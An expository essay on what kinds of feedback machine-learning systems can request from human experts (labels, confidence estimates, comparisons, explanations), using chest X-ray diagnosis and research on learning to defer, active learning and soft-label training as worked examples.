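# Choosing what kind of feedback to ask a person for: labels, uncertainty estimates and explanations

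## What can a system ask a person for, besides the answer?

Many machine-learning systems consult people. A hospital's image-reading system passes difficult scans to a radiologist, a social network sends doubtful posts to human moderators, and companies that build language models pay people to judge the models' replies. The designers of most such systems decide in advance what the person must supply, usually a bare answer such as "healthy" or "remove". A person who can give that answer can often give more, such as how sure they are or why they think so. Choosing a query form means deciding which of these things to request, either once for the whole system or separately for each case.

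### One X-ray, six questions

Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and may consult a doctor. It estimates a 50% probability that an image shows a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can ask the doctor about the image in at least six ways.

| Query form | What the system asks | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does this image show a pneumothorax? | Yes |
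| Probability | How likely is a pneumothorax? | 70% |
| Set of plausible diagnoses | Which diagnoses can you not rule out? | Pneumothorax, or a large air pocket inside the lung |
| Comparison | Which of these two images looks more like a pneumothorax? | The first |
| Correction | The model outlined this area as trapped air. What would you change? | The outline should stop at the fourth rib |
| Reasons | What in the image supports your view? | A thin line near the top of the lung, with no lung markings beyond it |

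The first row asks for a label, which names the class of the case. A probability usually implies a label, since a doctor who says 70% would say yes if pressed, but you can't recover the 70% from the yes. A set rules out some diagnoses and leaves the rest unranked. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a procedure in which the person proposes an initial set and an algorithm combines it with the model's evidence to produce a final set.

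The comparison alone does not determine the label of either image, because both patients might be healthy. Researchers who train agents from human feedback still use comparisons a great deal. According to *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), they usually justify this by assuming that people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to give one of them an absolute score. The system can request a correction only after the model has produced an outline, a report or a verdict to correct. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which sorts feedback along nine dimensions, characterises corrections by this direct reference to something the person has observed. The reasons in the last row make up a rationale, which may consist of marked evidence, named features or free text.

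In *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2021) compared about 60 strategies for choosing what to ask annotators. Their shorter classification separates what a question is about from the kind of answer it allows. A question can concern a single case, a comparison between cases, or a whole region of cases that fit a description. An answer can be distinct (a category, or yes or no), soft (a number on a continuous scale) or explanatory. In the table, the yes-or-no question and the comparison both take distinct answers, though they concern different things. The probability is soft and the reasons are explanatory. Corrections fit less neatly. The closest match in the survey is a question that proposes a class together with an explanation, which the annotator may accept or replace with another class or another explanation.

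The table has no region questions, such as "Among patients whose images show a thin line of this sort, what share have a pneumothorax?" One reply to such a question covers many patients, provided the system can describe the region in words a doctor understands.

Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2011), in *Active Learning with Multiple Views*, trace the study of question types to theoretical work of the 1980s, especially Dana Angluin's. In her work, a learner could ask whether an item was an example of the target concept, and also whether a proposed concept was equivalent to the target or contained it. Later theorists allowed for teachers who answered "I don't know" or gave wrong answers. But some questions that would help a learner are difficult or impossible for people to answer. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes a 1992 experiment in which Baum and Lang let a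 learner construct its own images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. Settles also found few practical uses for the equivalence question, because people can rarely describe exactly the concept they have in mind.

### How much an answer can carry

Information theory gives a way to compare answers of different kinds. Entropy measures uncertainty, and its usual unit is the bit, a word that Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, credited to J. W. Tukey. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit. For a yes-or-no matter where "yes" has probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

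H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy of a yes-or-no question, where *p* is the probability of "yes", is highest at even odds, when it is 1 bit. It falls to about 0.47 bits when *p* is 90% or 10%, and to zero when the answer is certain. The information in an answer is the entropy before it arrives minus the average entropy afterwards. A reply with only two possible values can never carry more than one bit, no matter how expert the person giving it is.

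Doctors also make mistakes, which reduces the information in their answers. Suppose the doctor is right 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has a pneumothorax. The model starts at 50%, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. A "yes" moves the probability to 90% and a "no" moves it to 10%. Either way, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the answer provided about 0.53 bits of information.

How much a reply tells the model depends on the starting odds as well as on the doctor. If the model had put the probability at 10%, there would have been only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to resolve. The same doctor would say "yes" on 18% of such images, and half of those answers would be false alarms, so a "yes" would raise the probability only to 50%. On average, the reply would provide about 0.21 bits of information, less than half of what it provided at even odds.

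Richer forms can get past these limits, sometimes by a little and sometimes by a lot. At even odds again, suppose the 90% is an average over two sorts of image, with the doctor right 99% of the time on one half and 81% on the other. If the doctor can tell the two sorts apart and says which this one is, the answer carries about 0.61 bits instead of 0.53. Asking about more things at once raises the limit much further. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) uses about 4,400 real chest X-rays, each of which at least three physicians had checked for four conditions: nodule or mass, airspace opacity, pneumothorax and fracture. Four yes-or-no answers can carry up to four bits, but only if the conditions are unrelated, each is at even odds and the physician never errs. A comparison between two images still carries at most one bit if the doctor has to pick one.

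Bits measure how much uncertainty an answer removes, but not whether removing it is useful. An answer can give a full bit of information about a patient's diagnosis without affecting treatment, if the treatment is the same for either diagnosis. The number of bits also depends on whether we measure uncertainty about this patient or about how to read X-rays in general.

### Deciding this case, or learning for later ones

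A system can use a doctor's reply to settle the current patient's diagnosis, or add it to the training data to change how the model reads later images. Writing on human feedback often conflates these uses, although separate fields developed around them.

Learning to defer, which belongs to the first job, means training a model either to decide a case itself or to hand the decision to an expert. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a cascade in which the model outputs either a prediction or PASS, and the human decides the passed cases. Training minimises the errors of the combined system. Older "rejection" methods were based only on the model's errors, which is a mistake when the expert is weak on the same cases. For example, a model should classify a doubtful image itself if the doctor does even worse on images of that kind.

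In a common formulation, the model either decides a case itself or hands it to an expert, who supplies only a label. A wrong decision by either adds 1 to the loss, and consulting the expert adds a penalty. If the model errs on 20% of images like this one and the doctor on 10%, handing over lowers the expected loss as long as the penalty is below 0.10. Ordinary training methods cannot easily minimise this loss directly, so *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proposes a smoother substitute that leads to the same solution given enough data.

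Active learning belongs to the second job. The learner chooses which cases a person should label, aiming for high accuracy from few labels. Settles gives an example with 400 artificial points in two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels reached an accuracy of 0.7, and one trained on 30 labels chosen where the classifier was least certain reached 0.9. In a second example, the cases were real newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, which were labeled only to train the classifier. The gap after 30 labels was smaller there, 0.81 against 0.73.

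A person's reply can be useful for deciding the current case but nearly useless for training the model. For example, if a patient's movement has blurred an X-ray in an unusual way, the doctor's "yes" may settle the diagnosis but teach the model little, because no later image will look like it.

The best form of feedback can also depend on whether the system uses it to diagnose the current patient or to train a model. In diagnosis, an answer matters only through its effect on the verdict. A label is enough if the system adopts the doctor's view, and a probability helps if the system has to weigh that view against the model's own estimate. Reasons help only if the system can use them to improve the verdict. In training, a remark such as "that line is a fold of skin" may apply to every image with a skin fold, so it can be worth the time it takes to write. Comparisons also seem more useful in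 training, because a model can learn an ordering from many pairs even though no single pair provides a diagnosis. A wrong label in diagnosis affects one patient directly, whereas in training it is one error among thousands and may average out unless the doctors share a bias.

Some evidence for this comes from text classification. Settles describes a 2006 system by Raghavan and colleagues that could query people about single words as well as whole documents. A person might say, for example, that "goalie" indicates hockey, which does not classify any particular document. Combining the two kinds of query worked very well for training, and people often found words much easier to label than documents.

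Many deployed systems need an expert's answer both to respond to the current user and to learn from. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025) models a question-answering service that starts with no data. For each query, the service either guesses, and never finds out whether it was right, or asks an expert and stores the answer. The paper notes that research on learning to defer typically starts from an existing dataset and measures losses at test time, while much of active learning ignores errors made during training. The paper's measure instead counts every wrong guess and every expert call from the first query on. One of its algorithms guesses only when a new query lies in the region enclosed by earlier queries that share an expert label. Under the paper's assumptions, which include an expert who is always right and gives only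 labels, this algorithm never errs and calls the expert less and less often.

Paying a fallible expert for an answer can also teach a system how to interpret that expert's answers. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its raw forecasts may not be worth their fee, but they may become worth it once the system has learned to subtract the bias. A system can therefore give up too early on an expert whose answers would have become useful, and the paper's method accounts for this when deciding whether to buy an answer. On four test streams, its total cost, including fees, was lower than that of seven alternatives that used every purchased answer unchanged. The method needs to learn the true outcome each time, which is easier for tomorrow's temperature than for an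 X-ray diagnosis.

### Whether, which, whom and how

A system that consults people must choose whether to ask, which case to ask about, whom to ask, and what form of feedback to request. Learning to defer deals mainly with the first choice and active learning with the second, but the two overlap. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) uses active learning to find out, from as few examples as possible, where a human expert makes mistakes, so that the model learns when to defer.

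Herde and colleagues distinguish two kinds of strategy for deciding whom to ask. One chooses the most useful question first and then a person to answer it. The other chooses the question and the person together, which takes more computation but avoids selecting an excellent question that no available annotator can answer well.

The kind of feedback a system asks for often follows from how the person and the model share the work, without anyone having chosen it. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems that combine human and machine decisions into three families. In the simplest, a person oversees the model and accepts or rejects each output, so the feedback is a yes or no. In the next, the model abstains on some cases and the person decides them alone, so the feedback is a label. Corrections and reasons fit only in the most integrated family, where the person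 and the model respond to each other's reasoning.

The form of feedback also interacts with the other three choices. It affects whether to ask at all, because an image that is not worth ten minutes of written reasoning may well be worth a five-second yes or no. It also affects who can answer, since a junior doctor may be able to say which of two images looks worse without being able to name the disease.

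Researchers have been slow to treat the type of feedback a system asks for as a choice. In 2009 Settles observed that most work in active learning had assumed that a system should ask for the same type of thing it is learning to predict, so a system that assigns labels asks for labels. In 2021 Herde and colleagues found a wider range of questions in use, but still listed combining several types within one strategy as future work. Pugnana and colleagues went further than deferral usually does by feeding the expert's answer into a second model. The answer can be a prediction, a statement of certainty, the result of an extra test or a whole medical report, but their system makes the same kind of request every time. They name as an open question which type of feedback is most useful for a given case, and suggest that a system may have to ask for a simple prediction on one case and an uncertainty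 estimate or a structured explanation on another.

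## When does a richer answer from an expert improve a decision?

In learning to defer, either the model or the expert decides each case alone. When the system hands an X-ray to a doctor, the doctor's verdict replaces the model's, and anything useful the model found in the image goes unused. In Learning to Ask, the framework of Pugnana and colleagues, a second model can combine the doctor's answer with the image, and the doctor can give information other than a verdict. A system can benefit from either combining knowledge or accepting richer answers, even without the other.

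### Why deferral can waste information

Pugnana and colleagues prove with a small example that deferral can fall short. Each case has two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which together determine its class. The machine receives only *x*₁ and the expert only *x*₂.

| *x*₁ (machine sees) | *x*₂ (expert sees) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose both features are 1, so the class is 3. The machine can narrow the class down to 2 or 3, and the expert to 1 or 3. Each has to guess between two classes and is right half the time. A deferral system must choose either the machine or the expert. If it gives the case to the machine with probability *s*, its expected accuracy is *s* × ½ + (1 − *s*) × ½, which is ½ for every value of *s*. A model that receives both features is always right.

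In the example the expert reports *x*₂, but a label would work just as well. An expert who sees that *x*₂ is 1 has to name class 1 or class 3, and a model that has learned the expert's habits can infer from either label that *x*₂ is 1. If the four classes are equally likely, identifying one takes 2 bits. The machine already has one bit, and the expert's label supplies the other. The example therefore shows the value of combining the machine's information with the expert's, but it doesn't show whether any other form of query is better than a label.

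Research on deferral has always allowed for experts who know things the model doesn't. *Predict Responsibly* assumes that the human decision-maker does, and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* gives privacy as one reason a model might lack the expert's information. But a deferral system uses that information only by letting the expert decide.

### The rule for asking

Learning to Ask has three parts. The standard predictor *f*(*x*) decides from the case alone. The enriched predictor *g*(*x*, *h*) uses both the case *x* and the expert's answer *h*. The selector *s*(*x*) equals 1 if the system asks and 0 if it does not. It can depend only on *x*, because the system has to choose before it has the answer. If the true class is *y*, the loss on a case is

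(1 − *s*(*x*)) ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *s*(*x*) ℓ(*g*(*x*, *h*), *y*),

where ℓ is the cost of a prediction, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Learning to defer is the special case in which *h* is a label and *g* just repeats it.

The framework's first theorem gives the best selector for any given *f* and *g*. Suppose the system may consult the expert on at most a share β of cases. It should then ask exactly when

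E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) | *x*] − E[ℓ(*g*(*x*, *h*), *y*) | *x*] > λ.

The left side is the loss that the system expects to save by asking. With no budget limit, λ is zero and the system asks whenever it expects any improvement. With a limit that binds, λ is set so that the expected saving exceeds it on exactly a share β of cases. (The proof assumes that savings vary continuously, so that ties don't matter.)

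Suppose a hospital can consult a doctor on 20% of its images. The system ranks the images by the expected reduction in error from the doctor's answer and sends the top fifth to the doctor. On one image, the answer would reduce the model's chance of error from 50% to only 45%. On another, the chance would fall from 30% to 5%. The second image ranks higher, even though the model was initially more confident about it.

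The threshold λ sets how much a question must be expected to reduce the loss to be worth asking. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar rule for systems that choose both an expert and extra information to give that expert, such as retrieved documents or further details of a suspicious payment. For a given expert, a source of information is worth using exactly when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the penalty for using it. The same source may correct one expert's mistake and add little to another's prediction, so the system has to consider experts and sources together. Learning to Ask avoids this complication because it has only one enriched predictor.

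Applying either rule requires an estimate of how much an answer will help, which means paying for answers during training as well. If each training record includes only one of *K* possible sources, chosen at random, a standard correction for the missing ones is to give the observed ones more weight. Montreuil and colleagues show that this multiplies one part of the variance of the estimated costs by *K*. A hospital comparing five query forms this way would therefore need many more cases to learn which is worth its price.

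In theory, an extra answer cannot make an ideal user's decisions worse on average, because the user could always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) develops this point for people who consult an AI system. A person who uses the advice optimally gains less from it if it overlaps with what they already know, or if they are already very accurate. The argument depends on optimal use of information, not on who consults whom, so it should also apply to a model that consults a person. But a trained neural network may be far from an ideal user, and can perform worse with an answer than without it.

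### When a label is enough

Many decisions have only two outcomes, such as healthy or ill. For a given image, an enriched predictor can respond to a doctor's yes-or-no answer in only four ways. It can ignore the answer and predict "healthy", ignore it and predict "ill", repeat it, or reverse it. Deferral already provides the first three, because the model can decide by itself or let the doctor decide. Reversing the answer helps only if the doctor is wrong more often than right on images of that kind.

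When there are two classes and the expert answers only yes or no, feeding that answer into a second model can't beat ideal deferral to a reasonably competent expert, however much the expert knows. The one exception is when the designers require the system to consult the expert on nearly every case. A system that defers must then accept the expert's answer even where its own model is more accurate, while a second model can override it.

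An answer with more than two possible values can improve a decision more than a binary answer can. The doctor in the earlier example is right on 99% of one half of the images and 81% of the other, and can tell the halves apart. The table shows how often the final decision is right, depending on how confident the model was beforehand and assuming the doctor is equally accurate on healthy and ill patients.

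| Model's confidence | Model alone | With the doctor's label | With the label and the doctor's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 85% | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 94.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 97% |

In the second row, the model gives an 85% probability that the patient is healthy. If the system has only the doctor's average accuracy, it should always accept the doctor's label, which is right 90% of the time. If it also has information about whether the image is in the easier or harder half, it can accept the doctor's label on the easier half, where the doctor is right 99% of the time, and use the model's prediction on the harder half, where the model is right 85% of the time and the doctor 81%. This raises average accuracy to 92%.

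In the top row, the doctor's certainty adds information in Shannon's sense but doesn't change the decision, because the system should follow the doctor on both sorts of image. Certainty helps most when the model's confidence is close to the doctor's average accuracy, because whether to follow the doctor or the model then depends on the image. In the bottom two rows, asking the doctor is useful only if the doctor can report certainty as well as a label.

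A system that can ask the doctor only a few questions should ask about the cases where an answer helps most, which in this example are those where the model is least sure. In those cases, a richer answer is no more useful than a label. It becomes more useful only when the system consults the doctor often enough to include cases on which the model is already fairly confident.

Some experiments with bare labels fit this reasoning. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares deferral with a method that can also fuse the expert's label with the model's prediction. The scores measure accuracy across levels of coverage, the share of cases that the model decides without the expert. Fusion had no clear advantage on two tasks with two classes. It scored 88.26 at detecting airspace opacity in chest X-rays, where two deferral methods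 scored 87.33 and 88.63, and it also scored between them on galaxy images. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, fusion was ahead, with 77.60 against 76.41 and 76.74. The fit is imperfect, because fusion also had no clear advantage on images of skin lesions, where there are more than two diagnoses. Each score averages only three training runs, so gaps of a point or less are weak evidence.

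Choosing which reader to ask made a bigger difference on the X-rays. The three readers were right on about 89%, 94% and 80% of images, and the methods above received a label from one of them at random. Zhang and colleagues' method chooses a reader for each image, then either adopts that reader's label or combines it with the model's prediction. It scored 91.53 using only labels.

### Training the two predictors

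Pugnana and colleagues tested two ways of training a Learning to Ask system. In the sequential version, they first train *g* on cases that all come with the expert's answer, with no charge for asking. They then train *f* and the selector using an existing deferral method, with the finished *g* in the expert's place. In the joint version, all three parts learn together. The loss on each case is

(1 − *w*)(1 − *p*<sub>*f*</sub>) + *w*(1 − *p*<sub>*g*</sub>),

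where *p*<sub>*f*</sub> and *p*<sub>*g*</sub> are the probabilities that the two predictors give to the true class. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the selector favours asking.

The sequential version relies too heavily on the expert. In a test on artificial data, *g* was about 20 points more accurate than the simulated expert, so the system could get a low loss by asking the expert about almost every case, and *f* learned too little. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) explains that the deferral loss allows this because it doesn't penalise the model for being wrong on a case that the system defers to an expert who is right. The model can then specialise in cases where the expert fails, but it stays weak on the others, which matters if a tight budget later forces the system to decide most cases without help. One remedy in the paper is to add an ordinary training loss that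 pushes the model to get every case right.

Penalizing the system for each question during training has a similar effect. On the X-ray task, a penalty of 0.2 raised the sequential version's accuracy at 90% coverage by about 16 points, bringing it close to the joint version's. The same penalty raised plain deferral's accuracy by about 3 points and slightly harmed the joint version, which did not have the problem.

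Pugnana and colleagues attribute this to joint training, which they say discourages needless questions. The training schedule may also have contributed. In the joint version, *f* had 200 passes through the X-ray data with an ordinary loss before the three parts began to learn together, while in the sequential version it had only 100 passes, all with the deferral loss. A fairer comparison would give *f* the same preliminary training in both.

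If some available combination of *f*, *g* and selector makes no errors, minimising the joint loss over the whole population of cases provably finds an error-free combination. Pugnana and colleagues have no equivalent proof for problems in which some error is unavoidable, which surely include reading chest X-rays.

The artificial data had four features and four classes. A decision tree that used two of the features simulated the expert, and a small neural network used the other two. The joint version was more accurate than deferral at every level of coverage. Both versions were much more accurate than deferral below 50% coverage, but the sequential version was less accurate than deferral from 70% upwards. The simulated expert gave only labels, so the whole gain came from combining the expert's knowledge with the network's, as in the example with *x*₁ and *x*₂.

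### The X-ray experiment

Only the X-ray experiment varied the query form. It used the collection of about 4,400 images mentioned earlier, in which several physicians had checked each image for four conditions. The system had to classify each image as healthy or not, where healthy meant showing none of the four conditions.

Pugnana and colleagues simulated the expert from the stored readings, so no doctor took part in the experiment itself. They first calculated the share of physicians who had reported each condition. For the richer answer, they gave *g* all four shares. For the bare answer, they drew each condition at random with a probability equal to its share, and the simulated doctor said "healthy" if none came up. If one of three physicians reported a nodule and nobody reported anything else, the richer answer is (⅓, 0, 0, 0), and the bare answer has a two-thirds chance of being "healthy".

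When the simulated doctor answered only yes or no, Learning to Ask performed about as well as deferral, and neither was much more accurate than the doctor alone. A simple explanation is that a second model had little to add, because there are only four ways to turn a yes or no answer into a verdict with two outcomes. It seems less likely that the doctors and the model knew the same things. Steiner and Shetty (2019), who introduced these expert readings in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, reported that their own model often found things that radiologists consistently missed, and vice versa.

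With the four shares, Learning to Ask beat deferral by up to about 5 percentage points, at 10% coverage. It beat both the simulated doctor and the model alone only at 5% coverage or less, when the system consulted the doctor on at least 95 of every 100 images. Consulting the doctor that often would save the hospital very little of its doctors' time. That coverage range is roughly where the example with the 99% and 81% doctor suggests that richer answers should help, although the agreement could be a coincidence.

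The size of the gain is uncertain. Each test set contained a fifth of the images, or about 875, so 5 points corresponds to about 44 images. Pugnana and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random splits of the data, which reduces the uncertainty, but all the splits draw on the same images.

They also trained each system once per split and then varied its threshold for asking to get results at different levels of coverage. Zhang and colleagues warn against this practice. They trained their own method for 20% coverage and again for 60%, then varied the threshold, and the two versions produced quite different curves. I would therefore not put much weight on the exact coverage at which the X-ray gain was largest.

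### What produced the gain?

The richer answer was graded, drew on several doctors and covered four findings, while the bare one was one doctor's single yes-or-no verdict. Because the answers differed in all three ways, the comparison doesn't show whether the system benefited from knowing how uncertain the expert was.

Extra doctors alone could account for a gain of this size. If three doctors are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, without anyone expressing any uncertainty. Real doctors tend to find the same images difficult, so the gain would be smaller, but it could easily be a few percentage points.

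The four findings could also help, even if they came from one doctor as plain yes-or-no answers. A verdict of "not healthy" leaves out what the doctor saw. If the doctor reports a fracture, the model can take into account how reliable doctors are on fractures and whether it also detects one in the image.

The shares also measure disagreement between doctors, which is different from the uncertainty of any one of them. Three hesitant doctors who all say "nodule" produce a share of 1, the same as three who have no doubt. One doctor who confidently says "nodule" when the other two disagree produces a share of ⅓. This experiment provides no evidence on whether people can report their own uncertainty accurately.

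The simulation may also have made the bare answer worse than a real doctor's. It drew the four conditions independently, although one physician's findings often go together. Suppose one physician out of three reports both a nodule and an opacity, while the others report nothing. Two of the three real physicians would call the image healthy, which is 67%. The simulated doctor does so only if neither condition is drawn, which has a probability of ⅔ × ⅔, or 44%. In other cases the simulation makes a healthy answer too likely. The richer answer involved no random draw, so part of its advantage could come from avoiding this artificial noise.

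### Did the same doctors set the answer key?

The true labels for these X-rays come from radiologists as well. According to Google Cloud's documentation of the dataset, three radiologists first read each image independently. If they disagreed on a finding, they reviewed the image again for up to five rounds, with access to each other's anonymous labels and notes. A majority vote settled the few disagreements that remained.

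This is a problem if the simulated expert's answers come from the same three radiologists. When they initially agreed on all four findings, both the bare answer and the richer one would automatically match the true label. On the other images, the richer answer would show how the panel first voted, while the bare answer would be a single random draw based on that vote. The overlap would make both kinds of answer look more accurate than an outside doctor's, and it could favour the richer kind.

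The experiment probably has this overlap. *Who Should Predict?* used the same X-ray collection and describes the true label as a consensus of several annotations and the human's answer as one of those annotations, chosen at random. But Steiner and Shetty mention four separate radiologists who also read the test images so that their accuracy could be compared with the model's. Google Cloud's documentation describes a file of individual readings but doesn't specify whether they come from the panel, these four radiologists or both.

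The readers also knew less than a hospital doctor usually would. They had the image, the patient's age and the direction of the X-ray, but no medical history or symptoms. A treating doctor might know that the patient had just fallen off a ladder, which is much closer to the example in which the expert sees a feature hidden from the machine. The experiment may therefore understate how much a model could gain from a doctor's knowledge, although the shared readers make the answers look too accurate.

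The gain might also differ on other images. Steiner and Shetty found that radiologists detected about 79% of pneumothoraces in this collection but only 52% in a second collection, which probably contained harder cases. The same radiologists read both. The value of a doctor's label could therefore change from one collection to another, as could the value of knowing more than the label.

The existing data would allow a cleaner test. For nodules and pneumothorax, readers could answer "present", "absent" or "hedge" (for uncertain), but Pugnana and colleagues treated every reading as a yes or no. A new experiment could give *g* the findings of one radiologist who was not on the panel for that image, once with the hedges and once with a forced yes or no in their place. The numbers of doctors and findings would stay the same, so any difference in accuracy would come from the expression of uncertainty.

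## Does it help to ask people how sure they are?

Asking people how sure they are is worthwhile if they tend to be surer when right than when wrong. The X-ray experiment in Learning to Ask could not test this, because its richer answer measured agreement among doctors rather than any one doctor's certainty. Other researchers have asked individuals how sure they are, with mixed results.

### How much confidence adds to a label

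Suppose an expert answers yes-or-no questions for which both answers are equally likely, and is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. Each answer reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72, so it provides 0.28 bits of information. Now suppose the expert also marks each answer "sure" or "unsure". Half the answers are sure, and 98% of those are right, compared with 62% of the unsure ones. Overall accuracy is still 80%, but a sure answer provides 0.86 bits and an unsure one 0.04. The average is 0.45 bits, about 60% more than without the confidence ratings.

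If the expert were right on 80% of both the sure and the unsure answers, saying "sure" or "unsure" would add no information, and the total would stay at 0.28 bits.

Confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. An expert who says "80%" every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use that number to tell a good answer from a bad one. Another expert might say "100%" for answers that are 98% right and "90%" for those that are 62% right. This expert is overconfident, but a system with a record of past answers can learn how often each confidence level is right and recover the full 0.45 bits. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) calls the ability to give higher confidence to correct answers metacognitive sensitivity. If an expert lacks this ability, a system cannot make up for it by correcting the expert's calibration afterwards.

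*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) corrected confidence in this way. More than 420 people answered questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading of long documents and detection of deception, and rated their confidence in each answer. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered the same questions. The researchers replaced each confidence rating with the accuracy they had observed at about that level, using a method that never reverses the order of two ratings. They then used the adjusted ratings to choose between the human's answer and the model's.

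The model alone was right on 68.9% of the test questions, the majority answer from people on 49.9%, and the combination on 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have gained almost 9 points instead of 0.4. Xu and colleagues trace much of the shortfall to the model's confidence, which was about as high on its wrong answers as on its right ones. A person's confidence is hard to use if the model's confidence doesn't indicate when its answer should be replaced.

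### Ways to ask, and a way to reward honesty

The simplest approach is to ask for one probability. With more than two classes, a single number doesn't show how the person would divide the remaining probability among the other classes, so some researchers ask for the two most likely classes with a probability for each. For a quantity, such as the width of a nodule, a system can ask for a range. For a comparison, it can ask how strongly the person prefers one option.

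People handle some of these forms better than others. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) cites psychological research in which people showed little general overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they had to give a numerical range. It also cites survey research which found that people asked to tick every answer that applies tend to pick the first plausible option and give the rest little thought, so a set collected this way may leave out classes they would have accepted. Asking for a separate yes, no or unsure on each class avoids this.

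The scale matters too. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* notes that a statement such as "75% confident I'm right" can be checked against results, while "very confident" cannot. The same review notes that a scale with too many levels may make ratings less accurate, because people are imprecise when they turn their sense of confidence into a rating.

People who are paid or judged by the probabilities they state may also have a reason to misstate them. A proper scoring rule removes that reason, because people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A doctor who believes that a pneumothorax is 70% likely therefore gets the best expected score by saying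 70%.

| Stated probability | Score if present | Score if absent | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The expected score in the second row is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. In general, a person who believes *p* and states *q* expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Without the squaring, the doctor would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and so would expect a better score by exaggerating.

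The Brier score also rewards sensitivity. The expert who always says 80% averages 0.16. An expert with the same accuracy who says 98% on the sure half and 62% on the unsure half averages about 0.13, although both are perfectly calibrated.

### From stated doubt to a training label

A model can learn from a person's doubt through a soft label, which gives a probability to every class. People rarely supply all the probabilities, so someone has to decide how to divide the rest. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) give the example of a person who assigns a 70% probability to a photograph showing a truck and 20% to it showing an automobile. With ten classes, spreading the missing 10% evenly gives each of the other eight 1.25%. If the person has also ruled out six of those, the remaining two get 5% each. The final soft label averages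 the labels from everyone who judged the image.

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between the soft label *p* and the model's prediction *q*:

H(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*<sub>*k*</sub> log₂ *q*<sub>*k*</sub>,

where the sum runs over the classes. Suppose the soft label for an X-ray is 70% pneumothorax and 30% no pneumothorax. A model that predicts 99% pneumothorax has a loss of 2.00, and one that predicts 70% has a loss of 0.88, the lowest possible. With a bare "pneumothorax" as the target, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100%, so training pushes the model towards certainty. The gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible one, here 1.12, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how far predictions are from the soft labels.

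### Six people who state their doubts, or 51 who don't

Collins and colleagues did early work on training a model with soft labels from individual annotators. They started from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For an earlier dataset, CIFAR-10H, about 51 people had labeled each image, each choosing one class, and the share of votes for each class became the soft label. Like the doctors' shares in the X-ray experiment, these shares don't show people's doubt when they all lean slightly toward the same class.

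For the new dataset, CIFAR-10S, 248 people judged 1,000 images. The researchers chose most of these images because the earlier voters had disagreed about them. About six people saw each image. They gave the most likely class and its probability, could add a second class with its own probability, and marked any classes that were definitely wrong. The researchers then trained three kinds of neural network on 7,000 images, changing the labels on only 900 of them.

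Networks trained on ordinary single labels had a cross-entropy of 2.03 when tested against the vote shares on 3,000 other images. Cross-entropy was 1.33 for networks trained on the 51 votes and 1.37 for those trained on the six people's stated doubts. Calibration error was 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20, respectively. The stated doubts of six people were therefore about as useful for training as the votes of 51.

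But the six people took longer in total, at 192 seconds per image against 92 for the single labels, because a full answer took a median of 32 seconds and a single label 1.8 seconds. Collins and colleagues conclude that the advantage is unclear once time is taken into account. They also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers would respond, so the probabilities may partly be forecasts of other people's votes, which would help them on a test made of votes.

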